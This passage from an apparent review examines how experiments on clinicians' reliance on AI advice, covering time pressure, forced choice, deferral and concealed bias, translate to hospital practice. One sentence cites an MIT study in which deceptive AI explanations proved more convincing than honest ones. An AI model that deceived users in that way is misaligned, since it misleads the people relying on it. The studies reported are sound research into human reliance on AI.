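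This makes it hard to judge a tool from patients' records. Suppose a tool correctly predicts that 40 of 100 patients will die without treatment. Doctors treat all 100, and 20 die. Someone who compared the prediction with the records would conclude that the tool had overstated the risk by a factor of two. A new tool trained on those records would predict a 20% risk of death for such patients, and might lead doctors to withhold treatment from the people who benefit most from it. Guerdan and colleagues call this problem intervention effects.

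They also describe selective labels, where an outcome is recorded only after certain decisions. For example, a biopsy result exists only for patients whom a doctor sent for a biopsy. Measurement error is another problem, and it can arise whether or not the decision affects the outcome. Developers often train a model to predict something convenient, such as the cost of a patient's care, when doctors care about medical need. If experimenters scored doctors' answers against cost, they would count justified doubts about the tool as mistakes.

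Guerdan and colleagues examined how often experimenters had studied these problems. They extended the survey by Lai and colleagues to work published in 2022 and reviewed 72 experiments in which people made decisions with the help of predictions. In 66, the design assumed that the recorded outcome was the one that mattered, that the person and the machine had the same information, and that decisions did not affect outcomes. None of the 72 manipulated the effect of decisions on outcomes.

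In the first drug experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians' own choices made the AI's false classification of patients look true. A jellybean task could not have revealed this effect, because participants' answers do not change the jar's contents.

Guerdan and colleagues suggest checking whether the real task is decision-dependent, listing the likely problems, and looking for experiments on the same kind of task. On that basis, a result from reading X-rays should carry over more easily to radiology than to choosing doses in intensive care. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a radiologist's decision can determine whether anyone finds out about a tumour, even though it cannot create or remove one. The framework also identifies threats without measuring them, and Guerdan and colleagues did not test whether matching tasks in this way makes laboratory results a better guide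 to practice.

### Why hospitals still need rates

A hospital deciding whether to buy a tool has to weigh its benefits against its harms, and it cannot work out how much weight to give a harm from knowing only that the harm is possible. Mitchell similarly argues that, for public agencies, even a high correlation between laboratory and field results may not justify an expensive programme. Mook himself, as quoted by Mitchell, accepted that research findings are ultimately interesting because they "help us understand everyday life".

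Safeguards make it even harder to infer harm in a clinic from an experiment, because they can cancel most of a real effect. Suppose a tool gives wrong predictions for 300 patients a year. If these predictions reduce doctors' accuracy by 5 percentage points, and colleagues or later tests catch 80% of the extra errors, three more patients a year will be left with a wrong diagnosis. If accuracy falls by 20 points and the safeguards catch only 20% of the extra errors, the number rises to 48. Both results are consistent with the finding that biased advice can change decisions, but a hospital might accept the tool only in the first case.

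The intensive care simulation by Festor and colleagues gives some idea of how much a safeguard might matter. If senior colleagues had always rejected the unsafe advice when asked, the share that got through would have fallen from 17% to 8%.

Safeguards can also fail together. Suppose two doctors each accept a tool's wrong advice half the time, and an error reaches the patient only if both accept it. If their mistakes are independent, a quarter of the errors get through. If both find the same recommendations convincing, as many as half could get through, in which case the second doctor would add no protection. An experiment on one doctor at a time cannot distinguish these cases.

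Knowledge of causes still has a practical advantage over a rate measured in a single hospital. The rate may be out of date as soon as the vendor updates the tool or the hospital changes its staffing. A finding that recommendations influence clinicians more than flags do could remain useful through both changes, because designers could use it to decide what to alter. Experimenters could also test safeguards as causes, for example by randomly assigning some participants a second reader who has not seen the AI's advice. They would then know how much of the harm a second reader removes in the laboratory, but a hospital would still have to find out how often its own tool is wrong and how often its staff have time for a second reading.

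## Time pressure in the experiment and in the clinic

Hospital staff often have too little time for a second reading, or even for a careful first one. AHRQ, the US government's health care quality research agency, warns that people over-rely on automation particularly when they are short of time or have a heavy workload. If so, experiments without time pressure make clinicians look more careful than they are at work.

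The experimental evidence on time pressure is mixed. In some experiments, hurried people follow more wrong advice, but in others they stick to their own first answer. Most experimenters create hurry with a countdown on a screen, which differs in several ways from a busy ward.

### A simple model of checking

Suppose a clinician checks a recommendation with probability c, and a check exposes an error with probability d. The clinician rejects wrong advice only if both happen, so:

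share of wrong advice accepted = 1 − cd

If checks expose 90% of errors and the clinician checks 80% of recommendations, 28% of the wrong advice gets through. If a busy shift cuts checking to 40%, the share rises to 64%.

Time pressure can also make each check less accurate. In *The PERFORM Study*, residents in obstetrics and gynaecology answered 73.2% of questions about clinical scenarios correctly without a time limit and 49.6% with one. The timed questions were harder, and adjusting for this raised the timed score to 56.5%. If d fell similarly, from 0.73 to 0.57, acceptance would rise from about 42% to 54% even if clinicians still checked 80% of recommendations.

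The remedy depends on which of the two probabilities is low. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations. The paper suggests that accepting advice may save effort, or that the advice may be hard to verify. A reminder to check could help in the first case but would do little in the second.

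The model leaves out clinicians who ignore advice to save time. A hurried clinician who has already decided may not read the recommendation. If clinicians ignore a share i of all recommendations, they accept (1 − i)(1 − cd) of the wrong ones. A hurried clinician who ignored half of all recommendations and checked 40% of the rest would accept 32% of the wrong ones, slightly more than the 28% an unhurried clinician accepts, but would also miss half of the good advice.

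The model also assumes that people first read the advice and then decide whether to check it. In *Automated decision aids*, Loft (2023) suggests that an aid in a simulated air traffic control task may sometimes trigger a response more directly instead of serving as an adviser. People might then have no separate moment in which to check.

### When the advice comes first

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* provides the clearest evidence that time pressure increases over-reliance. In its second experiment, 316 members of the public spent 20 minutes prescribing medicines to sick aliens using written rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Over-reliance was the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that people followed.

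Half of the conditions had two timers on the screen. One counted down the 20 minutes, and the other a recommended 60 seconds for each alien. The second timer turned red when the 60 seconds ran out, but participants could carry on. The table leaves out a group that received a mixture of formats.

| When the advice appeared | Timers | Accuracy score (maximum 1) | Seconds per alien | Over-reliance |
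|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Before the person's own answer | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| After the person's own answer | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

When the advice came first, the timers raised over-reliance by 18 percentage points. If checks exposed 90% of errors, people would have gone from checking about 66% of recommendations to about 46%. The increase was smaller and less certain when people answered before seeing the advice.

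Under time pressure, accuracy hardly fell in either group with advice, because the AI was usually right, but it fell much more among people without advice. A tool can therefore help hurried clinicians on average while making them more likely to follow its errors.

Time pressure can even improve results when an aid is very reliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier work by Stephen Rice and David Keller in which people with enough time tended to ignore such an aid and did worse than the aid alone. When rushed, they followed it more and did as well as the aid or better.

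Early advice may influence people through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. Moving away from that answer takes effort, so people with little time may stop too soon. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) proposes giving people more time when the AI is less confident, particularly if they know something the AI does not. According to *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs*, the researchers found that extra time helped people rely on their own knowledge instead of accepting the AI's prediction.

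In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested professionals under time pressure. Their 28 participants, nearly all pathologists and most with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they did so again with a real AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

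The team counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA test. Pathologists changed a correct estimate to a wrong one that matched the AI's error in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. This 7% rate looks low compared with the over-reliance rates in other experiments, partly because the 280 include every assessment, even those in which the AI was right.

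When pathologists switched to a wrong answer, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent. However, each condition had only 19 such cases, and the errors varied widely, so the eight-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Across all images, the pathologists' average reliance on the AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, was also higher with the countdown (0.54) than without it (0.48), a statistically significant difference. But this scale, like the absolute version of the weight of advice, counts movement away from the AI's figure as well as towards it. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the increase may reflect hurried estimates varying more from one round to the next.

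Time pressure does not seem to strengthen every bias. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), which used the same design, reports that pathologists relied on the AI more when it agreed with their mistaken first estimate, but time pressure appeared to weaken this tendency.

These researchers inferred people's checking from their answers. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured it more directly. They asked 45 novices to find guns and knives in X-ray images of bags by using the mouse to move a small window across each image, and recorded how much of the image each person uncovered. One group had five seconds per bag and the other ten. For half the bags, an aid that was right 85% of the time first indicated whether there was a weapon.

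When a bag contained no weapon, people searched less of it if they were under time pressure or if they had the aid, but time pressure did not strengthen the aid's effect. Rieger and colleagues suggest that people had little reason to depend on the aid, because they were slightly more accurate without it (88.3% against 86.3%). They also note that earlier researchers, who found more dependence under time pressure, had used much tighter time limits.

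### When people answer first

A deadline can make people less likely to follow an AI's suggestion when they have already committed to an answer. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) used spatial reasoning and count estimation tasks, and separately varied the time people had for a first answer and the time they then had to weigh an AI's suggestion. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to consider its suggestion. The effect of having less time for the first answer depended on the task.

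Anchoring could explain both sets of results. People need time to move away from whatever came first, whether that was the advice or their own answer, so a short deadline would keep them closer to it. The experiments described here did not test this directly, and the luggage results do not fit it well, but it would explain why the timers in the alien experiment did more damage when the advice came first.

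Time pressure during the first look may work differently because it leaves people less sure of their own answer. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 members of the public pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. After the faces disappeared, participants said whether both showed the same person, saw the decision of a simulated facial recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again.

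Participants changed their answer more often after a two-second look (17.7% of pairs) than after a ten-second look (14.8%), partly because their hurried first answers were worse and so conflicted with the system more often. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell by 44% of its starting value with two seconds, 45% with five and 31% with ten. The difference between conditions was not statistically significant, but each person saw only two system errors per condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

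Rieger and Manzey studied a simulated medical search task in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*. As in the alien experiment, advice helped most when people were in a hurry. Hua and colleagues report that a highly reliable aid reduced the harm from time pressure in this task, although people searched less of the images.

The alien experiment suggests that recording a judgement before seeing the advice would help hurried staff too, though it would add about 14 seconds per case. Better explanations may help less. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people had 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. More transparent advice helped them choose correctly but did not remove the harm from the shorter deadline.

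### Hurry on a ward

A ten-second countdown limits the time for each case separately, so time saved on easy cases can't be used on hard ones. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists are usually in a hurry because of the number of specimens waiting. Under that kind of pressure, they can still decide how long to spend on each case. A pathologist with 60 slides and four hours could spend one minute on each of 50 easy slides and 19 minutes on each of the other ten.

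This freedom protects patients only if the pathologist can tell which cases need more time. A biased tool may give a wrong answer with high confidence for a patient who looks typical, and a clinician with a long list might spend only a minute on that case. A heavy workload could therefore do more harm when the tool's errors are biased than when they occur mostly in visibly difficult cases.

A phone call can also interrupt a check halfway, and the clinician may return to find the machine's recommendation still on the screen but have forgotten the reasons for doubting it. But a break can also help someone see a case afresh. Fatigue builds up over a shift, so a doctor at the end of a quiet night may check badly even without a deadline. Rosbach and colleagues mention sleep, emotional state and relations at work among the stresses that their countdown could not reproduce. None of the experiments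 described here interrupted participants or tested them after a night on call.

### Errors in both directions

Clinicians may catch more bad machine advice in experiments without time pressure than they would in a clinic. In the intensive care simulation by Festor and colleagues, physicians stopped most unsafe recommendations, but they had about an hour for six patients and no other work. In *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence–Supported Shared Decision-Making in UK Primary Care*, many patients doubted that their general practitioner would have time to review an AI tool during a consultation, and one said appointments lasted five or ten minutes at most.

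People may also keep hurrying after a timer is removed. In an earlier experiment with the same aliens, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. After working with timers, they kept up much the same pace without them, and over-reliance on advice that came first did not differ significantly between the two kinds of block. Experimenters who test the same people with and without a deadline, as Rosbach and Hua did, may therefore underestimate the effect of hurrying. Clinicians from busy hospitals might also keep to their working pace in an experiment without a deadline.

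Short deadlines in an experiment can also overstate how much wrong advice clinicians end up following, because they remove the pauses and second looks that ordinary practice allows. Suppose hurried clinicians accept 64% of wrong advice at first, but half of those cases come up again the next morning, when a fresh check catches 90% of the errors. Clinicians would then be following about 35% of the wrong advice, but an experimenter who stopped at the first answer would report 64%. The second look would help less if clinicians had become attached to their first decision, or if the patient had already received the treatment.

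How well an experiment's time limit, or lack of one, reflects clinical work depends on the setting. An experiment without a deadline is probably a poor guide to a crowded emergency department, where staff must act on their first decision. A ten-second countdown is probably an even worse guide to a ward where a team reviews each patient daily. The countdown is less artificial for estimating tumour cells, which pathologists normally do with a brief look.

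### What hospitals would need to measure

To set a realistic deadline, experimenters need to know how long clinicians normally spend on each case. Hua and colleagues cite target times of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger at passport control, but an officer does more in that time than compare two faces. They also report that people usually take five or six seconds to match faces without a deadline, so only their two-second condition clearly hurried the decision.

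The average time per case is not enough to set a realistic time limit in an experiment. The pathologist with 60 slides averages four minutes per slide, but a four-minute limit would cut short all ten difficult slides and put no pressure on the rest. Hospitals would need to record the full spread of times, separately for easy and difficult cases and for quiet and busy shifts, along with the number of patients waiting.

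They would also need to know how long clinicians take to decide after the advice appears, particularly when the decision differs from the advice, since that is the time available for checking. Records of interruptions, reopened cases and changed decisions would show how often clinicians take a second look. Computer logs can supply much of this data, but an image can be open without anyone looking at it.

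Published research offers little information about how much time hospitals allow clinicians. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies. Of the 73 diagnostic studies with measurable outcomes, only nine had time or efficiency as their main measure. Even those nine may show how quickly people work in a study, which can differ from the time a hospital allows them.

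*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised simulation in which researchers recorded both the length of each consultation and whether the physician's diagnosis matched an incorrect AI suggestion. When physicians worked without help, the researchers still generated suggestions but didn't show them, so they could see how often physicians made the same mistake without the advice.

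Hospitals would have to repeat the measurements after introducing a tool, because the tool itself can change the pace of work. *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline−based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board* describes an AI that helps doctors plan cancer treatment. Before its introduction, every doctor took more than 30 minutes to settle on a diagnosis and treatment plan. Six months later, 67.7% took 30 minutes or less. If managers used the time saved to add patients to each list, clinicians could have less time to check the advice than they had when the tool arrived.

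## Forced choice and the missing option to defer

A clinician who has enough time may still want to put off a decision. Someone who doubts a machine's diagnosis can order a test, check on the patient the next day, ask a colleague, start a treatment that is easy to stop, or record the doubt in the notes. Forced-choice experiments allow none of this, and researchers count a reluctant guess the same as a firm decision.

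Most of the experiments on biased advice let participants accept or override the advice, but not defer. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025), a testbed in which software plays the psychologist, treats all three as the smallest set of actions that covers a clinician's response to AI advice. Doubt is common in medicine. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) reports that about 15–30% of cell samples from thyroid lumps fall into categories that are neither clearly benign nor clearly malignant. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, clinicians who look for skin cancer described asking a colleague as a familiar step when unsure, and some now also ask an AI.

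### A worked example

Suppose clinicians receive 100 wrong recommendations and would reject 60, accept 15 and be unsure about 25. If they have to choose, and they follow the advice in 80% of the unsure cases, they accept another 20, so measured over-reliance is 35%. If they can defer, it is 15%, and the 25 unsure cases go to a colleague or wait for a test.

The number of errors that reach patients depends on what happens to those 25 cases. If colleagues assess the patients afresh and make the same mistake as the machine in five of them, 20 of the 100 errors get through. But if the colleagues see the machine's recommendation and follow it as often as the unsure clinicians would have, 35 errors get through, and deferring has taken time without preventing any errors.

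Clinicians will also defer when the advice is correct. In the intensive care simulation by Festor and colleagues, physicians wanted senior help in 40% of trials before seeing the AI's recommendation, in 36% after a safe recommendation and in 57% after an unsafe one. If a tool gave unsafe advice 5% of the time and physicians asked for help at those rates, 1,000 recommendations would produce about 370 requests, fewer than 30 of them about unsafe advice. Junior physicians asked more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), so an experiment without the option to defer would probably distort juniors' behaviour most.

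Tests take time too. Pathologists can use immunohistochemistry, a stain that marks particular proteins, when they cannot tell from the ordinary slide whether tissue is cancerous. *Artificial intelligence for advance requesting of immunohistochemistry in diagnostically uncertain prostate biopsies* reports that pathologists spent an average of 17.9 minutes on cases that did not need the stain and 33.4 minutes on those that did.

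These delays may mainly affect the patients a tool is biased against. If a tool underestimates heart disease in women and doctors defer whenever its advice looks odd, fewer women will be misdiagnosed, but more will have to wait for a correct diagnosis.

### Response formats compared

The experiments described so far differ widely in what they let participants answer.

| Experiment | Possible answers | Some of what a clinician might do instead |
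|---|---|---|
| Adam and colleagues, crisis calls | Police or medical help | Send both, or ask the caller more questions |
| Vicente and Matute, tissue samples | Positive or negative | Report an unclear result, or request another sample |
| Vinas and colleagues, unproven drug | Treat or not, then a rating of the drug from 0 to 100 | Wait, or treat provisionally and review |
| Festor and colleagues, sepsis simulation | Doses of two drugs, confidence from 1 to 10, whether to stop the machine, whether to ask for senior help | Change other treatments, or adjust the dose an hour later |
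| *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, written cases | One of 14–16 treatment plans | Ask a colleague, or examine the patient again |

When a question allows only two answers, people can choose the same one for different reasons. A participant who called the police might have thought the man dangerous, or might have had no idea and followed the AI's suggestion. The written sepsis cases let physicians express more uncertainty because some of the plans were conditional, such as giving less than a litre of fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the patient did not respond.

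The number of listed answers can change a decision. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, gave 402 US physicians two written cases without AI advice. In each, the physician could keep the current plan or switch to a suggested alternative. Physicians switched in 44% of decisions when they saw one alternative and in 62% when they saw two or more. An influential earlier experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir found the opposite effect. Switching fell from 47% to 28% when physicians saw a second alternative.

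Random guessing would raise the switching rate from 50% with one alternative to 80% with four. But in the opioid case, the rate rose from 31% with one alternative to 55% with two, then stayed about the same with three or four, so guessing does not explain the result well. Adding or removing an answer may change the decision even if the advice stays the same.

### When no answer is correct

Vicente and Matute's samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells had no correct answer, but participants still had to call each one positive or negative. In the third experiment, people who had already worked with the biased AI put 74% of these samples in the category its errors favoured, compared with 53% for people who had not yet used it. The difference shows that using the AI had biased people towards that category.

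The 74% figure does not show how strongly participants who had used the AI leaned. If they could have answered "can't tell", they might have done so almost every time or almost never, and the figure is compatible with both. A slight leaning could still matter for a borderline patient if the doctor had to decide at once, but it would matter less if the doctor could take another sample.

A survey about self-driving cars gives some idea of how often people would decline to answer. The Moral Machine experiment had asked people whether a car that was about to kill someone should swerve or continue. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* added "no preference" as a third answer, and people chose it in nearly one scenario in five. The main results still held up, with respondents favouring saving more lives and saving people who obeyed the law.

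### Partial influence

A yes-or-no count of whether people followed the advice can't show that someone followed part of it. In *Indirect Influences*, 228 critical care physicians chose plans from a grid of fluid and vasopressor amounts. Some saw a single plan recommended by a real AI model, which often did badly on these complex cases. They chose exactly that plan in 26.8% of decisions, while physicians without advice chose it in 8.0%.

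When the recommendation was poor, physicians who saw it also chose a plan one step away from it on the grid more often than physicians without advice did (38.8% against 25.5%), although this difference could be due to chance. In a simple count, these choices would be rejections, but they were much more likely than choices further from the recommendation to be plans that an expert panel had rated best. Physicians with a recommendation chose one of the best plans 56.3% of the time, whereas they would have done so 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the AI. They could not have improved on the AI's plan in this way if they had been able only to accept or reject it.

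Advice can also lead people to change their answers without accepting it. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis, and then answered again. They rejected the AI's diagnosis in 104 of the 499 cases where it differed from their own, and in 14 of those 104 they switched to a third diagnosis. They could not have done so if they had been limited to two answers.

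Probability scales capture finer differences, but the answers can be hard to interpret. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. They rated the likelihood of each finding on a slider, said whether it was present, and could mark it for a colleague's opinion. About three quarters of the ratings were 0%, which was where the slider started. Some of these ratings may reflect certainty that a finding was absent, while others may mean that the radiologist didn't touch the slider.

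In the same experiment, the AI displayed a probability for each finding and a red triangle if that probability was at least 60%. Radiologists who saw this information from the start reported 20% of the findings that the AI rated at 55–59% and 48% of those it rated at 60–65%. The evidence can hardly differ that much between the two ranges, so the triangle, a yes-or-no signal, probably influenced the radiologists beyond the effect of the probability itself.

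### Answering before seeing the advice

Physicians can agree with wrong advice without having adopted it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where they saw its mistaken suggestion. But physicians who never saw the suggestions matched the AI's mistakes in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). The advice seems to account for at most the difference of 17 percentage points, which could also be due to chance.

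Asking participants for an answer before they see the machine's advice helps researchers separate agreement from influence, but participants may then defend that answer. They may look for evidence that supports it, or be reluctant to admit that their effort was wasted. Asking first can therefore reduce the reliance that researchers are trying to measure.

*Who Goes First?* tested this by assigning 11 of the radiologists to see the AI's output with the X-ray and eight to answer before seeing it. Those who saw it at once reported 71% of the findings the AI had flagged, against 65% for those who answered first. The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's output. On findings that radiologists seldom disagree about, they were more accurate than the other group when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94%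 against 96%). The differences and the groups are small, but the results are consistent with a first answer making people harder to influence in either direction.

Studies with laypeople show a larger effect. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether defendants were guilty, using witness testimony and help from a fictitious AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy particularly when people saw it before making their own judgement. The paper also describes earlier work in which people looking for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal followed wrong advice less often if they answered before seeing it.

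When the AI is good, clinicians can do worse if they answer before seeing its advice. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians scored 75% on diagnostic cases without AI, 82% when they used it as a second opinion, and 85% when they consulted it first. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but those who consulted it first did 8.9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

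Clinicians differ in how readily they change a first answer after seeing AI advice. The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* switched to correct advice in only 10% of the cases where they had started with a wrong answer. In the ear study, clinicians accepted the AI's diagnosis in 79% of the cases where it differed from theirs. The dermatologists trusted their system less than a general audience did in a similar study, which may explain part of the gap.

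Not every change of mind comes from the machine. In the ear study, clinicians gave up 46 correct diagnoses after seeing the AI's output, but in 33 of these cases the output matched their original diagnosis, so wrong advice cannot explain the change.

Experiments in which participants give a first answer before seeing the machine's advice are probably a good model of a hospital where doctors must record a diagnosis before the software shows its own. They are likely to understate how much doctors rely on the software where its recommendation is on the screen from the start.

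### Experiments with an option to hold back

No published experiment seems to have given a random half of its clinicians the option to defer while showing all of them the same wrong advice. Festor and colleagues let all their physicians ask for help, so their results cannot show what difference the option made.

The closest randomised test used online workers. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked them to judge, with help from an AI, whether film reviews were positive or negative. In two experiments, some participants also saw a second opinion on every review. They followed the AI less often both when it was wrong and when it was right, whether the second opinion supposedly came from another worker or another AI.

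In a third experiment, with 336 people, some participants had a button for requesting a second opinion. Only 34% to 39% of them pressed it. Among everyone who had the button, over-reliance did not fall significantly, and people rejected more of the AI's correct answers. The 31 people who used the button and received opinions that usually agreed with the AI followed 47% of its wrong answers, compared with 61% for similar people without the button, and did not reject significantly more correct ones. But these 31 had chosen to ask, so they may have differed from the others in ways the researchers did not measure. They still had to answer positive or negative, so the experiment tested asking for help rather than deferring a decision.

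The low use of the button gives reason to doubt the worked example's assumption that every unsure clinician would defer. The veterinary radiologists also marked only about 1% of findings for a colleague. They did so more often when they disagreed with an AI whose output they had seen from the start. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, radiologists who had seen the output from the start marked it for a colleague 22% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had answered first.

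AI advice can also discourage people from seeking more evidence. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted cancer diagnosis improves the efficiency of pathologists in prostatic biopsies* (Eloy, Marques and colleagues, 2023), four pathologists read 105 slides without AI and, at least two weeks later, with it. They could request an extra stain or consult the original report as a second opinion. With the AI, they requested the stain in 36% of readings instead of 46%, and a second opinion in 7% instead of 12%. Their accuracy was about the same (93.8% with the AI and 95.0% without).

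*Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry* questions how well this result applies to routine work. The pathologists knew that every slide already had a stain, they could view it freely, and what they saw in the first round might have influenced them in the second. However, *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* also found that fewer cases needed extra stains when pathologists at three English hospital centres used AI in their routine work.

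Ordering fewer tests is a benefit when the tool is accurate, but when it is biased, a skipped test might have exposed the error. A forced-choice experiment cannot detect this harm because participants cannot order tests. Removing the option to defer can therefore hide some of the harm from biased advice as well as exaggerate the rest.

### The case for forced choice

Forced choice lets researchers compare groups' error rates directly. When participants can defer, two groups might each accept 15% of the wrong recommendations, but one might defer 5% and the other 25%. A researcher could not say which group protects patients better without knowing what would happen to the deferred cases.

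Some real decisions also leave little room for delay. An ambulance service has to send someone or not, and a breast-screening reader has to recall a woman or not, although recall is a way of getting more evidence. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants had to decide under a countdown whether injured patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In 58 of the 70 decisions with a wrong recommendation, participants answered before it appeared. Their first answer was correct in 31 of those 58, and they abandoned it in only two. Even for a decision with two answers, the effect of wrong advice may depend on whether it arrives before the person has answered.

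Some institutions also impose a forced choice. Agudo and colleagues modelled their experiment on RisCanvi, a system that estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its assessment and have one button to confirm it and another to change it. They disagree with it 3.2% of the time. Letting participants defer would make an experiment less realistic for this system.

Where clinicians can defer, researchers can ask them which answer they would give if they had to act now, and then whether they would actually act or defer. In the worked example, the first question would produce the same 35% acceptance rate as a forced choice. The second would show that 20 of those 35 acceptances came from clinicians who would rather have waited or asked someone.

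## Hiding the bias from participants

Participants might defer more often, or check more carefully, if they knew the advice was biased. Experimenters usually don't tell them. Some also misinform participants about where the advice comes from or how often it is right, and a participant who believes them may have good reason to follow wrong advice.

### Omission, invented advice and overstated accuracy

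The simplest way to hide a bias is not to mention it. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, told some participants only that an AI system offered recommendations to help doctors classify tissue samples. The first ten trials also excluded the samples that the AI always got wrong, so that participants would not lose trust in it early. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, participants read beforehand that the researchers would ask about their attitudes to information and AI. They learned only at the end that some of the AI's feedback had been deceptive.

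Other experimenters make up the advice and present it as the output of an AI. In the eardrum experiment by Hedman and colleagues, a researcher invented the AI's answers, and participants did not know this when they made their diagnoses. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study of moral decisions, participants believed that an autonomous AI was doing the task alongside them, while an assistant secretly played recorded messages in a robotic voice.

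Synthetic AI is common. Raees and Papangelis, in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found it in seven of the 22 experiments they reviewed. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so the share among clinical experiments could be quite different. Hedman, as well as Lyell, Gaube, Festor and their colleagues, used advice written by people.

Experimenters can also overstate how accurate the advice is, even when it comes from a real model. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues did this in *Deciding Fast and Slow*. In their first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, using the model's prediction and facts such as absences and past failures. The researchers told them that the model was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice cases for which this was true. But the model was right for only 70.8% of the cases used to train it and 66.5% of the remaining cases.

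In the final task of 36 cases, the researchers also reversed eight of the model's correct predictions, which left 58.3% of the predictions correct. They explained that they had stated a high accuracy because they wanted to induce anchoring and had little time to train participants.

In a milder medical example, Lyell, Lustig and colleagues ran a chest X-ray simulation and described the tool's errors as occasional, although half of its advice was wrong. This study is separate from Lyell's earlier work on electronic prescribing.

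### When it is reasonable to follow wrong advice

Following wrong advice leads to a wrong answer, but it may still be the best decision given the information someone has. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, shows when this is true.

Suppose a person has to choose between two answers that are equally likely at the outset. The person is right 73% of the time, about as often as the unaided clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. An adviser is right with probability *a*, the person with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so:

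probability that the adviser is right = *a*(1 − *p*) / [*a*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *a*)*p*]

The table works this out for the accuracy that Rastogi's participants were told and for the accuracy they met in the final task.

| | Stated accuracy (85%) | Accuracy in the final task (58.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser right and person wrong | 0.85 × 0.27 = 0.230 | 0.583 × 0.27 = 0.157 |
| Person right and adviser wrong | 0.15 × 0.73 = 0.110 | 0.417 × 0.73 = 0.304 |
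| Probability that the adviser is right when they disagree | 0.68 | 0.34 |

Someone who believed the stated figure would expect to gain by switching to the adviser's answer, but switching in every disagreement would give the wrong answer about two times in three. Under these assumptions, participants would do best to side with whoever is right more often, and the researchers had misinformed them about who that was.

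Rastogi's participants were probably less accurate than this imaginary person. In a second experiment with the same task, people without advice were right 61.9% of the time. The model was right about 60% of the time, although the researchers again described it as 85% accurate. When such a person and the model disagreed, the model would be right 78% of the time if it were 85% accurate, but 48% of the time at its actual accuracy.

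The economist Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects to calling the participants' behaviour biased. Collins argues that it was reasonable for them to treat the stated accuracy as credible, particularly since the practice cases had confirmed it. The same tendency also helped them when the AI was right, as participants with its advice then did much better than those without it.

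The defence of the participants is weaker for easy cases. Someone who is 95% likely to be right about a case should keep their answer even when an adviser with 85% accuracy disagrees, because the adviser would be right in only 23% of such disagreements. Rastogi and colleagues reversed predictions in cases where they expected participants to know better. Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had ten seconds per case and 67% when they had 25, so many of them could evidently see that something was wrong.

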